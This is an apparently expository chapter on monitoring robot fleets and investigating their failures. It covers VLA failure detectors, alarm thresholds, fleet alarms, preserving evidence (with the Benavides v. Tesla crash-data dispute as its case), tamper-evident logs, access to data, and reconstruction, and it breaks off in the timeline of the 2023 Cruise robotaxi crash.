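Robots with a vision-language-action model (VLA) can attempt thousands of tasks, too many for people to write a check for each one. Researchers have therefore trained detectors that produce a failure score at each step of an episode (one attempt at a task).

Some detectors measure how unfamiliar the robot's input is. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes one called FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful episodes, so nobody has to collect examples of failures. Its best version trains a network to turn camera features and joint positions from those episodes into random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. Familiar observations land near the centre of that distribution and unfamiliar ones tend to land far out, so the squared distance from the centre serves as the failure score.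 Unfamiliar input does not always mean failure, though, so the detector may raise a false alarm when a robot correctly folds a towel of a new colour, or miss a failure when it drops a familiar towel.

Other methods estimate the model's uncertainty by comparing its plans. Many VLAs plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts disagree, the model may have lost track of the task. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines this check with a measure of how unfamiliar the input is, and adds little computing time because it reuses plans the model has already made. But Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) found in *FailureSpot* that one common failure is a robot repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. The robot's successive plans then agree, so a consistency check alone would probably miss this failure.

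SAFE, the detector built by Gu and colleagues, uses the VLA's internal features, which are the numbers in its last layer just before it produces a movement. When they plotted these features for one model, failing episodes from different tasks drifted into the same region, which they call the "failure zone". They then trained a small network to turn the features into a failure score. This network adds less than a millisecond to each step.

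SAFE learns from one label per episode, success or failure, and applies that label to every step. If a robot carries a pot correctly for twenty seconds and then drops it, SAFE labels the twenty good seconds as failure too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing episodes. Its training method requires the highest failure score in a failed episode to exceed the highest in a successful one, and the scores within a failed episode to be higher after their sharpest rise than before it. Ma and colleagues instead have people mark the moment when each episode first goes wrong.

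Labelling by outcome works poorly for near misses. If the robot nearly drops the pot but recovers, the episode counts as a success, so training pushes the score down at the moment a safety reviewer would want to see. The labels by Ma and colleagues record when such an episode went wrong and when it recovered, which is close to a list of near misses, although most recovered grasps have no bearing on safety.

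A vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, can also detect failures directly from the video. The monitor gives it the frames so far and prompts it to classify whether the task is failing. This needs no access to the robot's own model, and some vision-language models can also generate an explanation of the failure afterwards. However, they are slow. Park and colleagues tested one with eight billion parameters that took 2.3 seconds per step, during which time a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 2.8 metres. It was also less accurate in simulation, at 71% compared with 84% for their small detector. Their rule flagged an episode if the model classified any single frame as a failure, so one wrong answer among hundreds was enough to cause a false alarm.

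### Results on real robots

Most of these studies report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly left unflagged. Guessing scores 50%. A detector can score 90% by catching every failure but wrongly flagging a fifth of the successes, or by catching four fifths of the failures with no false alarms. Two detectors with the same score can therefore need review teams of very different sizes.

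Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. The best scoring method on the robot averaged about 74%, and the best in simulation averaged about 76%. The detector usually raised its alarm before a successful episode would have finished, often at a visible event such as a fold coming undone.

Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on 13 robot-arm tasks, collecting 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and keeping three tasks out of training. SAFE's simpler version separated failures from successes better than the other methods they tried. Across the simulated benchmarks, it scored a random failed episode higher than a random successful one 78% of the time on unseen tasks, compared with 74% for the best alternative.

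Park and colleagues then compared their own detector with SAFE on another robot arm, using cube and kitchen tasks. On cube tasks from training, SAFE scored 99% and their detector scored 97%. On new cube tasks, SAFE fell to 80% and their detector fell to 91%.

The newest of these detectors, from October 2026, also predicts the effect of a movement before the robot makes it. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train one network to recognise failure in the current images and another to predict the input the recogniser would receive after the proposed movement. Either network can raise an alarm. They ran the detector live on a two-armed robot but did not let alarms stop the robot, so that every method could be scored on the same episodes.

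| Detector | Trained on failures? | Real robot and tasks | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) | No | Two arms: towel folding, spill cleaning | About 74%, averaging the best method in each setting |
| SAFE, as tested by Park and colleagues | Yes | One arm: new cube tasks, new kitchen tasks | 80%, 88% |
| Hide-and-Seek (Park and colleagues) | Yes | The same tasks | 91%, 97% |
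| ReAP (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | Two arms: folding cloth, stacking plates, picking cubes | 71%, 90%, 80% |

The rows come from different tasks and alarm settings, so only the two from Park and colleagues are directly comparable. The tests are also small. Liu and colleagues used 40 episodes per task, and the plate-stacking robot succeeded about three times in four. If the test set had the same success rate, it contained about ten failures, so catching one more would have raised the score by five percentage points.

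Warning time trades off against accuracy. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, one method raised its first alarm 16% of the way through failed episodes on average, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. Another method, tested on a different robot model, reached a balanced accuracy of 81%, but its first alarm came 81% of the way through on average. On the same model, ReAP scored 77% and raised its first alarm a third of the way through on average. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the episode. They also measure time from the start of the episode, so they don't show how long the robot had left to react. A stricter measure proposed by Or counts an intervention only if it comes before the last moment at which it could still prevent the action.

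Failure detectors do worse on long tasks and new ones. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% on simulated tasks averaging 253 steps, but 78% on household tasks averaging 8,557. Both figures use whichever alarm setting worked best, so they are somewhat inflated. ReAP's score fell to 68% on simulated tasks it had not trained on. It also fell from 77% to 68% on one VLA when Liu and colleagues trained ReAP on another VLA's episodes, so an operator who replaces a robot's model should also retest the failure detector.

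### Setting the alarm threshold

A failure score is only a number, and somebody has to decide how high is too high. The usual method is conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from the scores of successful episodes. In a simple version, engineers use some successful episodes to find the average score at each moment. They then take 99 others and write down, for each, the furthest its score ever rose above that average. They sort these 99 numbers and take the 95th smallest as the margin h. The detector raises an alarm at time t if

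$$s_t > \mu_t + h$$

where s is the score and μ the average. If a new successful episode resembles the 99, its own largest rise is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of landing above the 95th. The published detectors mostly also let the margin vary over time, because some phases of a task are noisier than others.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Small calibration sets also limit how strict the threshold can be. With n calibration episodes, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). Liu and colleagues had 20 episodes for two of their real tasks, so the method couldn't guarantee a rate below about 5%.

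The larger problem is that the formal guarantee assumes new episodes resemble the old ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration episodes together with the new ones would make no statistical difference. A new lamp, a worn gripper or even a new task can violate it. The guarantee therefore does not strictly apply when Gu and colleagues set SAFE's threshold on familiar tasks and test it on unfamiliar ones.

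Xu and colleagues set the threshold with the usual towels and starting positions, then gave the robot a crumpled towel beside a blue spatula, or a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones. In some of these tests the detectors flagged nearly every episode, including the successful ones. The researchers point out that many of the successes were slow and jerky, and perhaps deserved an alarm. Even so, an operator who had expected false alarms in 5% of successful episodes would soon switch the detector off.

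One response is to train and calibrate the detector on more varied episodes. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, did this for SAFE by adding episodes with clutter, extra objects and reworded instructions. On a real arm running one VLA, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of failures caught, from 0.41 to 0.54. A rule that flagged every episode would have scored 0.73 on the same test, because more than half of the episodes failed. On a second VLA, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for that rule. Rajaprakash and colleagues also state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

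### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

In these experiments, between about a quarter and a half of the episodes typically fail. A fleet that failed so often would not stay in business, and rarity changes what an alarm means. Suppose a fleet completes 100,000 episodes, of which 100 are silent failures. A detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the 99,900 good episodes. It raises 90 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

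$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.3\%$$

If half of the episodes had failed, as in many laboratory tests, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

The 2% false-alarm rate in this example is also optimistic. Park and colleagues average their main results over thresholds that allow false alarms in 15, 20 and 25% of successful episodes. At 15%, the fleet would have nearly 15,000 false alarms. To catch 90% of failures and have half of all alarms be real, the fleet would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, or one successful episode in 1,110. A conformal threshold that guaranteed that rate would need at least 1,109 successful calibration episodes, all from conditions like the fleet's own.

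How much the false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If each one stops a robot in a busy aisle, the 1,998 needless stops are expensive and may cause accidents. If each alarm just saves the recording, all 2,088 take up only about 117 gigabytes, at 56 megabytes for 14 seconds of compressed video from four cameras. A detector can therefore be a good trigger for the recorder even if it raises far too many false alarms to control the robot.

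### Choosing which episodes people review

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each of the 2,088 alarms needs about 70 hours. A second check can shorten the list. Suppose the operator also compares the robot's weight before and after each delivery, and this check confirms 90% of the real failures and 2% of the false alarms. About 81 real failures and 40 false alarms remain, so about two thirds of the remaining alarms are real, but nine more real failures are missed. The calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they share a sensor or a clock.

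Reviewers should also rank alarms by the harm that could have followed. They should look at a moderate score from a robot moving fast near people before a high score from one that dropped a sock. Some of the 1,998 false alarms will be near misses, in which the robot went wrong and recovered, so reviewers should check how the robot completed a task even when it succeeded.

Ma and colleagues instead use people's time to improve the detector. They send reviewers the episodes with the most uncertain scores and ask them to mark when the failure began. Labelling 15% of the episodes from the training tasks this way worked better than labelling the same number at random. For one VLA on unseen tasks, their measure of how well the detector separated failing moments from normal ones rose from 78 to 91 out of 100. But reviewers aren't sent the failures that the detector confidently scores as normal,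 which are the ones an operator most needs to know about.

Estimating how many failures the detector misses requires checking episodes it did not flag. In the example, 97,912 episodes raised no alarm, and ten of them were failures. A reviewer who checks 1,000 of these at random will probably find no failures. By a standard statistical rule, finding none in n random checks means, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 checks, that limit is 0.3%, so there could still be up to about 290 missed failures. Ruling out more than 100 would take about 2,900 checks with no failures found.

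Operators can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily where failures are more likely or more harmful, such as after a software update, at a new site, or just below the alarm threshold. They then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They should also choose part of the sample before the episodes begin, because the recorder may overwrite the data before anyone asks for it. Complaints, refunds and footage from other people's cameras add cases that neither the detector nor the sample would find.

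### Alarms for the whole fleet

Some failures look normal when you look at each machine alone. Each of the Coco robots in Chicago was rerouting, which delivery robots often do, and only a count across the fleet showed that several were rerouting at once.

Take a fleet of 600 robots, each of which asks remote assistance for help about once an hour. Together they send ten requests a minute. If the requests arrive independently, the number in a minute follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 3.2. Twenty requests in one minute are therefore

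$$\frac{20 - 10}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 3.2$$

standard deviations above normal. Twenty different robots may each have made one ordinary request, so no alarm on any single robot would have gone off. Requests from Waymo's robotaxis surged in this way during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

Three standard deviations is still a low threshold for a count that someone checks every minute. By chance alone, 20 or more requests will arrive in about 0.35% of minutes, roughly five times a day. Raising the threshold to 25 reduces false alarms to about one every two weeks. A minute with no requests is equally rare and should also trigger an alarm, because the robots may have lost their connection.

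Requests are not fully independent, because rain, darkness and the end of the school day affect many robots at once. The expected number of requests should therefore depend on the hour, the weather and how many robots are working. Otherwise the alarm will go off on wet afternoons, and staff will learn to ignore it.

Splitting the count of requests by software version, district or supplier can reveal a problem that is hard to see in the total. Suppose a tenth of the fleet has a new software version and normally sends one request a minute. If that rises to six, the fleet's total rises from 10 to 15. A total of 15 or more happens by chance about every 12 minutes, but six or more requests from a group that averages one happen by chance less than once a day. Each extra group adds false alarms, though. With an alarm set at six requests a minute, an operator watching 50 groups of this size would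 get about 43 false alarms a day, so the threshold has to rise with the number of groups.

Counting help requests misses failures in which the robot never requests help. To find those, the operator can count events that tend to accompany trouble, such as repeated grasps, hard braking, manual restarts and refunds. A single restart that a worker makes without leaving a note gives investigators almost nothing to examine, but forty restarts in a morning, all on robots that received the same update overnight, are enough to open a review.

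## Keeping the evidence and getting access to it

Some of the evidence may already be gone by the time a fleet alarm triggers a review. Recorders overwrite old data, updates replace the software that was running, and a damaged machine may be on its way to a scrapyard. How much a reviewer can learn depends heavily on what people do in the first few hours after the failure.

### The first hours

Responders first make the machine safe by stopping it from moving, keeping people away and dealing with any damaged battery. On a well-designed machine, they can cut power to the motors but leave the computer on, which preserves anything still in volatile memory. If one switch controls both and somebody is trapped, responders should use it even though that data will be lost.

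Next, somebody has to stop the recorder from overwriting its data. A small ring buffer can lose an event within minutes, so only an automatic trigger or a remote command is quick enough. Other people's cameras also overwrite their footage. In *Incardone v. Royal Caribbean Cruises Ltd* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, a cruise line's surveillance video had been overwritten, and the plaintiffs wanted permission to argue that the jury should hold the missing footage against the company. Under US federal rules, a court can tell jurors to presume that lost data were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side. An operator that carelessly lets a buffer overwrite data risks a milder penalty, so the threat of sanctions is a poor substitute for an automatic lock.

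The evidence also has to be protected from the machine's own maintenance software, because an update can replace the version that failed and clean-up routines often delete files after uploading them. Disconnecting the machine from the network helps prevent this, but doing so immediately can interrupt an upload or block the remote command that locks the buffer. If the operator can respond within minutes, it should lock the data on the machine and the server, check that the upload arrived, and then disconnect the machine. Otherwise it is safer to disconnect first and keep the local copy.

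If the computer is still running, an examiner saves the contents of its memory before shutting it down. The computer should then stay off until the examiner has copied its storage. Deleting a file usually removes only its directory entry and marks the space as free, and the data remain until something overwrites them. Starting the computer writes new logs and may install an update, and a flash drive may erase the free space on its own. The examiner therefore connects the storage through a write blocker, which allows read commands and blocks write commands, and copies every bit, including the space marked as free. All later analysis uses the copy. If the storage is encrypted, the key may be in a chip on the original circuit board, and the copy may be unreadable without that board or the manufacturer's help.

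Somebody also has to save the cloud records and remote assistance messages, which have their own deletion schedules. Server access logs are worth saving too, because they show whether anyone later opened or deleted a file. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also proposes preserving organisational records, such as design changes after release, documented safeguards and the route by which staff approved a decision. The operator should keep copies of the software and model weights, since a version number is little use if the company has deleted that version. It should also save the version numbers for the rest of the fleet, so that reviewers can compare the robots that failed with those that didn't.

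Somebody keeps a chain of custody throughout, recording who held each part, when, and what they did to it, including every time they switched it on. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman advises Tesla owners to let nobody touch the car's computer after a serious crash, and to keep a chain of custody for the memory card inside it. The lawyer Mike Nelson advises them to have their insurer put the car on hold. He has seen an insurer sell a wreck whose parts ended up all over North America.

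### Benavides v. Tesla

Several of these steps went wrong after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to find it, and the car ran through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, was killed, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had used the accelerator to go faster than the 45-mile-per-hour limit. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times because he ignored its warnings to pay attention.

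After the crash, the car's computer packed its video, sensor data and other records into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. The car uploaded the file automatically and Tesla's system confirmed receipt, according to *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, an August 2025 Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui. The car then "unlinked" its local copy, which marked it for deletion, as was standard practice for Teslas. The upload took about three minutes, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, an account based on trial transcripts that openly takes the plaintiffs' side.

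For more than five years, nobody outside Tesla could get the file. Corporal David Riso, who investigated the crash for the Florida Highway Patrol, testified that in May 2019 he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. He said the lawyer told him to write a letter instead and told him what to put in it. Electrek concludes that the lawyer worded the letter to leave out the snapshot. Riso's testimony supports this account of the conversation, but Electrek inferred the motive.

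In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers, the media unit behind the touchscreen and the Autopilot unit, to a Tesla service centre. A technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never powered up the Autopilot unit, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data at the time of the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, told Thadani and Siddiqui that powering up the unit starts automatic processes, possibly including software updates, that use the same storage as the snapshot.

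Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and the plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Judge Beth Bloom's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) gives Tesla's explanation for not producing the snapshot. Tesla's system normally lists each snapshot in an index under the ID of the car's Autopilot board, then unpacks it and spreads the files across its servers under a trip ID. Tesla said that its search found the forward camera video and some diagnostic logs but neither ID, so it concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. This inference was weak because the file could exist without an index entry.

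In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, recalled that Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The hacker objected, and the two sides eventually agreed on terms for extracting the data. That October, greentheonly opened a forensic copy of the unit's storage and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and a record that Tesla had received the snapshot. This account comes from newspaper interviews, since the hacker did not testify. Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

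The plaintiffs' team used the recovered data to make a video of what the car had detected. The car registered a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, it was 1.9 seconds from the vehicle and 1.3 seconds from the pedestrian. The plaintiffs also argued that log data Tesla had produced late showed that the radar detected the parked Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, or 3.8 seconds. Both sides used the video at trial. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury it showed that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, stressed that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending.

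The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately deleting the server copy, steering the police away from the snapshot and trying to overwrite what remained in the car. An Autopilot software engineer and manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. The testimony was sworn, but "probably" makes it partly an inference, and it is hard to reconcile with Tesla having had the data all along. Perhaps someone deleted the packed file or its index entry while the unpacked contents stayed on other servers. Smith called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety.

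On 14 April 2025, Bloom ruled that Tesla's "negligent failure" to find the data had cost the plaintiffs time and money, and ordered it to pay the related fees and costs. She refused to decide the case against Tesla as a punishment. She found too little evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy them, and the plaintiffs had everything three months before the trial. She also called the burden of proving bad faith for such a severe penalty exceptionally high, so the ruling doesn't establish that everyone at Tesla acted innocently. A state judge, Michael Robinson, made a harsher finding, of "willful" violations, in a separate Tesla case, as Electrek (2025) reported at the time. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026) mistakenly attributes that finding to Bloom.

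In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. About $43 million was its share of $129 million in compensation, and the other $200 million was punitive damages. Opinions differ on how much the missing data influenced the jury. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant impact. Koopman and Nelson pointed instead to Tesla's marketing, its driver monitoring, and its decision to let Autopilot run on unsuitable roads. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the jury should not have heard the evidence about the data. It added that Bloom had found Tesla's handling of the data after the crash too loosely connected to the plaintiffs' injuries to support punitive damages.

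Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the judgment could still change.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

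According to Electrek, Moore also recovered the snapshot's SHA-1 checksum. This kind of checksum, called a hash, is a short number computed from the whole file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so two copies with the same hash are almost certainly identical. However, researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a new recorder should use a stronger method such as SHA-256.

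A recorder can link its entries by including each hash in the calculation of the next:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here r is the new entry, H is the hash function, and the double bar joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000, its hash no longer matches. To hide the change, they have to recalculate all 9,501 hashes from that entry onwards. An ordinary computer can do this in well under a second, so the chain gives no protection against someone who holds the entire log and can replace it.

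Digital signatures make replacement harder. The recorder signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the secret key never leaves a protected chip in the robot, an employee who edits the server's copy can't sign the new version. An operator that also keeps the key on its servers can still sign altered records.

A simpler protection is to send the latest hash to someone else, such as an insurer or regulator. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a robot that sends one every minute sends about 46 kilobytes a day. The recipient learns nothing about the robot's surroundings, but can later check whether the log up to that minute has changed. The most recent entries remain unprotected until the next hash is sent, so the recorder should also send one whenever an event trigger fires.

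| What happened to the record | Hash chain held only by the operator | Latest hash also held by an outside party |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited one old entry | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edited an entry and recalculated every later hash | Missed | Detected, if a hash covering the entry had already gone out |
| Someone deleted the last few minutes | Missed | Detected, if a hash covering those minutes had already gone out |
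| A camera frame never reached the recorder | Missed | Missed |
| The perception software reported a vehicle that wasn't there | Missed | Missed |

Neither method catches the last two problems, because the recorder calculates its hashes from whatever reaches it. If the Starship robot in Arizona detected a vehicle that didn't exist, a hash chain would have preserved that mistake. Sequence numbers can reveal a lost message if the sender numbers messages before they reach the recorder, but not a camera that was switched off or data that the designers never chose to record. Someone who changes the recorder's software before the event can also make it sign false entries. Reviewers still need independent evidence, such as a witness or another camera, to check whether a record was true when written.

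In the Tesla case, matching hashes could have shown that the recovered file was the one the car had uploaded, but they wouldn't have repaired Tesla's index. Sending the file's hash and upload time to an outside party on the night of the crash would have been more useful, because that party could have told Riso in 2019 that the file existed and that Tesla had received it.

### Who gets to see the data

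After a serious incident, the injured person may have to prove that the machine was defective, investigators have to explain what went wrong, and insurers need to divide the blame before they can settle claims. All of them may depend on data held by a company that could be liable. Their interests are not identical, though. For example, a national association of property and casualty insurers signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal on liability and punitive damages.

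Operators often object that the data contain trade secrets, a claim Waymo has made about data on its robotaxis' stoppages. The objection is reasonable for source code and model weights, which a competitor could copy. It is much weaker for 14 seconds of video, speeds and motor commands from a single collision, because a competitor would learn very little from them.

The security objection is stronger. Logs can contain network addresses or passwords, and a detailed record of how a safety layer responds to odd sensor readings could help an attacker. But security measures can also block investigators. According to greentheonly, Tesla has tightened its controls so much that the same extraction would be impossible after a crash today. If only the manufacturer can unlock the storage, an injured person's expert who has the machine can no longer recover the data from it after a search for that data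 has failed.

Privacy is also a concern, because robots film people who never agreed to it, sometimes inside their homes. Sidhu and colleagues warn that privacy concerns remain even when companies replace names with codes or combine many people's data. But privacy is a better reason not to publish footage than to withhold it from someone the robot injured. Access laws don't always help that person. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot is not its user.

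Redaction, which means removing or hiding parts of the data, is the usual compromise. It works reasonably well for releasing footage to the public, but it is less reliable than it looks because one missed frame can identify someone. A face in view for 14 seconds at 30 frames a second appears in 420 frames, and software that misses 1% of them leaves the face visible in about four. Redaction can also remove evidence. Blurring a pedestrian's face hides which way they were looking and, like compression, makes the images less useful for replay. The original therefore has to be kept, with its hash and a list of every change, and someone other than the operator should check what the operator removed.

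Giving only investigators access avoids most of these problems, because police or a safety agency can examine the unredacted data in confidence. This works only if the investigators know what to ask for and can read what they receive. Riso had the right computer in June 2019, but he relied on the manufacturer to read it. Regulators also depend on operators to be frank, and Cruise did not mention in its early reports that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. The injured person has to trust a conclusion they can't check. Courts can reduce this problem with a protective order, which lets each side's experts see confidential material but forbids them to use it outside the case.

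The most direct protection against an operator losing or withholding evidence is an independent custodian, an organisation that holds a copy on behalf of everyone involved. The Florida Highway Patrol became one almost by accident when it kept the computers for five years, which allowed the plaintiffs to recover the data. A formal custodian needs secure storage, rules for releasing data and funding that doesn't depend on pleasing operators. It would also attract hackers, but limiting what it holds reduces that danger. It could receive hashes all the time and full recordings only after a trigger. If 600 robots each had one trigger a day, at 56 megabytes per recording, the custodian would receive about 34 gigabytes a day, which is cheap to store. The recordings should be encrypted, but the custodian must be able to unlock them without the operator's consent, or the operator could still block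 access.

For serious injuries, combining a custodian with a protective order seems best, with redaction reserved for anything released to the public. Smaller incidents may not justify the expense, but keeping a copy of the hash with an outside party would at least make later changes detectable.

People who get access to the data also need it in a usable form. Bolado (2025) reports in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* that a Florida state judge penalised Tesla for repeatedly failing to produce vehicle-testing records and then handing them over in a format that made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs". Koopman describes the format on Tesla's memory cards as proprietary and the data as very laborious to extract. An access order should therefore cover the files, the definitions of the message types, the software needed to decode the messages, and any encryption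 keys.

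## Reconstructing an incident and finding its causes

Once reviewers can read the files, they usually start by aligning the clocks and merging every source into one timeline. Then they compare the real scene with what the software perceived, run the software again on the recorded data, and test suspected causes in simulation. The order matters because errors in each step carry over into later steps.

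### Aligning the clocks

Suppose a robotaxi's camera clock is 50 milliseconds behind the clock in its motion computer, and the car is travelling at 15 metres per second. A reviewer who pairs each image with the motion data bearing the same timestamp will misplace the car by

$$\Delta x = v\,\Delta t = 15 \times 0.05 = 0.75 \text{ metres}$$

which could make a stop just short of a pedestrian look like a collision.

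If the recorder logged the offset between the clocks, the reviewer can subtract it. Otherwise the reviewer looks for an event that both clocks recorded, such as a knock that appears as a spike in the accelerometer and a jolt in the video. One shared event gives the offset at that moment, but clocks also drift. If one gains 50 microseconds a second on the other, which is ordinary for cheap quartz, two clocks that agree at the start of a trip will differ by 50 milliseconds after about 17 minutes. With two shared events some time apart, the reviewer can correct both errors by fitting a straight line:

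$$t_{\text{motion}} = \alpha\, t_{\text{camera}} + \beta$$

Here β is the offset between the clocks and α is their relative speed. A third shared event can be used to check the fit. The slowest sensor limits the precision. A camera taking 30 frames a second can time a knock only to within about 33 milliseconds, or half a metre at this speed.

Each entry in the merged timeline needs a source, a margin of error, and a note of whether somebody measured it or inferred it. If two entries are closer together than their margins of error, the reviewer doesn't know which came first and should leave the order open. The timeline should also continue after the machine stops, because what people did next may have made the harm worse or hidden it.

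### Comparing the scene with what the software perceived

The reviewer next reconstructs the scene from the raw images and distance readings, preferably before opening the software's object list, which could influence what they see. They then look for where the software's version first departs from the scene, whether in sensing, perception, prediction or planning. That first fault may not have caused the harm, so the reviewer goes on to replay and simulation.

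### Why a replay can differ from the original

In a log replay, engineers run the software again on the recorded sensor data. They should first replay the version that failed, to check that it fails again. If that version now detects a pedestrian it missed in the incident, the replay can't show whether a newer version fixes the failure.

Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) build each movement from random noise, so a replay needs the original random seed to reproduce the same result. Even without deliberate randomness, a graphics processor can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In *Audita*, a method for dividing responsibility among several agents, Du and Chen (2026) found that processing requests in parallel was enough to prevent an exact replay, so they ran replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

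Thread timing can matter more. A robot's programs run side by side, and the order in which they finish varies. Suppose the planner runs ten times a second and a detection arrives 2 milliseconds before its next run. On a slightly busier computer, the detection arrives just too late, and the planner uses it 100 milliseconds later. A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves another 1.5 metres in that time. Replay software can force the original order only if the recorder stored it.

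Engineers may also lack the original model, map or calibration. If they replay the incident with a newer version, they see how the machine would have behaved with that version, which may differ from what it did in the incident. A replay that starts two seconds before a crash may also lack information the original software had, because a tracker combines many earlier observations.

One replay of an incident isn't enough. If the original failure appears in 60 of 100 replays, it depends partly on chance or timing, and a repair that does nothing would have a 40% chance of appearing to work in a single test.

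Recorded data also stays the same when new software makes a different decision. If the new software brakes half a second earlier, the next recorded image still shows the view from where the old software drove the car. Replay can therefore test perception and the first changed decision, but engineers need a simulator to see what would have followed.

### Changing one thing at a time

In counterfactual re-simulation, engineers build a simulation of the event, check that it reproduces what happened, and then change one factor. If the harm no longer occurs, that factor made a difference.

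Repairs are hard to test in simulation because other people may react to the machine's new behavior. In the simplest simulation, they follow their recorded paths whatever the machine does, so a driver behind a car that now brakes earlier will run into it. Engineers can make the simulated driver react, but the result then depends on how realistic those reactions are, so they should vary the reactions and report the range of results. A repair that prevents the collision for every plausible driver is much more convincing than one that works only if the driver reacts within half a second.

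Some counterfactuals mostly avoid this problem, because nobody has time to react or nobody's reaction would matter. Several of these concern the crash that did the most damage to the robotaxi company Cruise.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a driverless Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

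Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of its robotaxi crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with California's utilities regulator, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Exponent inspected the car, interviewed engineers and reviewed the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, but it depended on Cruise for the data. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merges the timelines from the two reports and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

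Exponent set time zero at the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

| Seconds from contact | What happened | What the robotaxi's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk | Tracked her, predicted that she would clear its lane, and kept accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | Predicted that neither she nor the Nissan would enter its path |
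| −2.0 | The Nissan was carrying her forward | Lost track of her, then recognised her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Continued at 18.4 mph without braking |
| −0.25 | She lay in front of the car | Detected "occupied space" and began to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph | Classed the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stopped | Judged that it was not yet in an acceptable stopping place |
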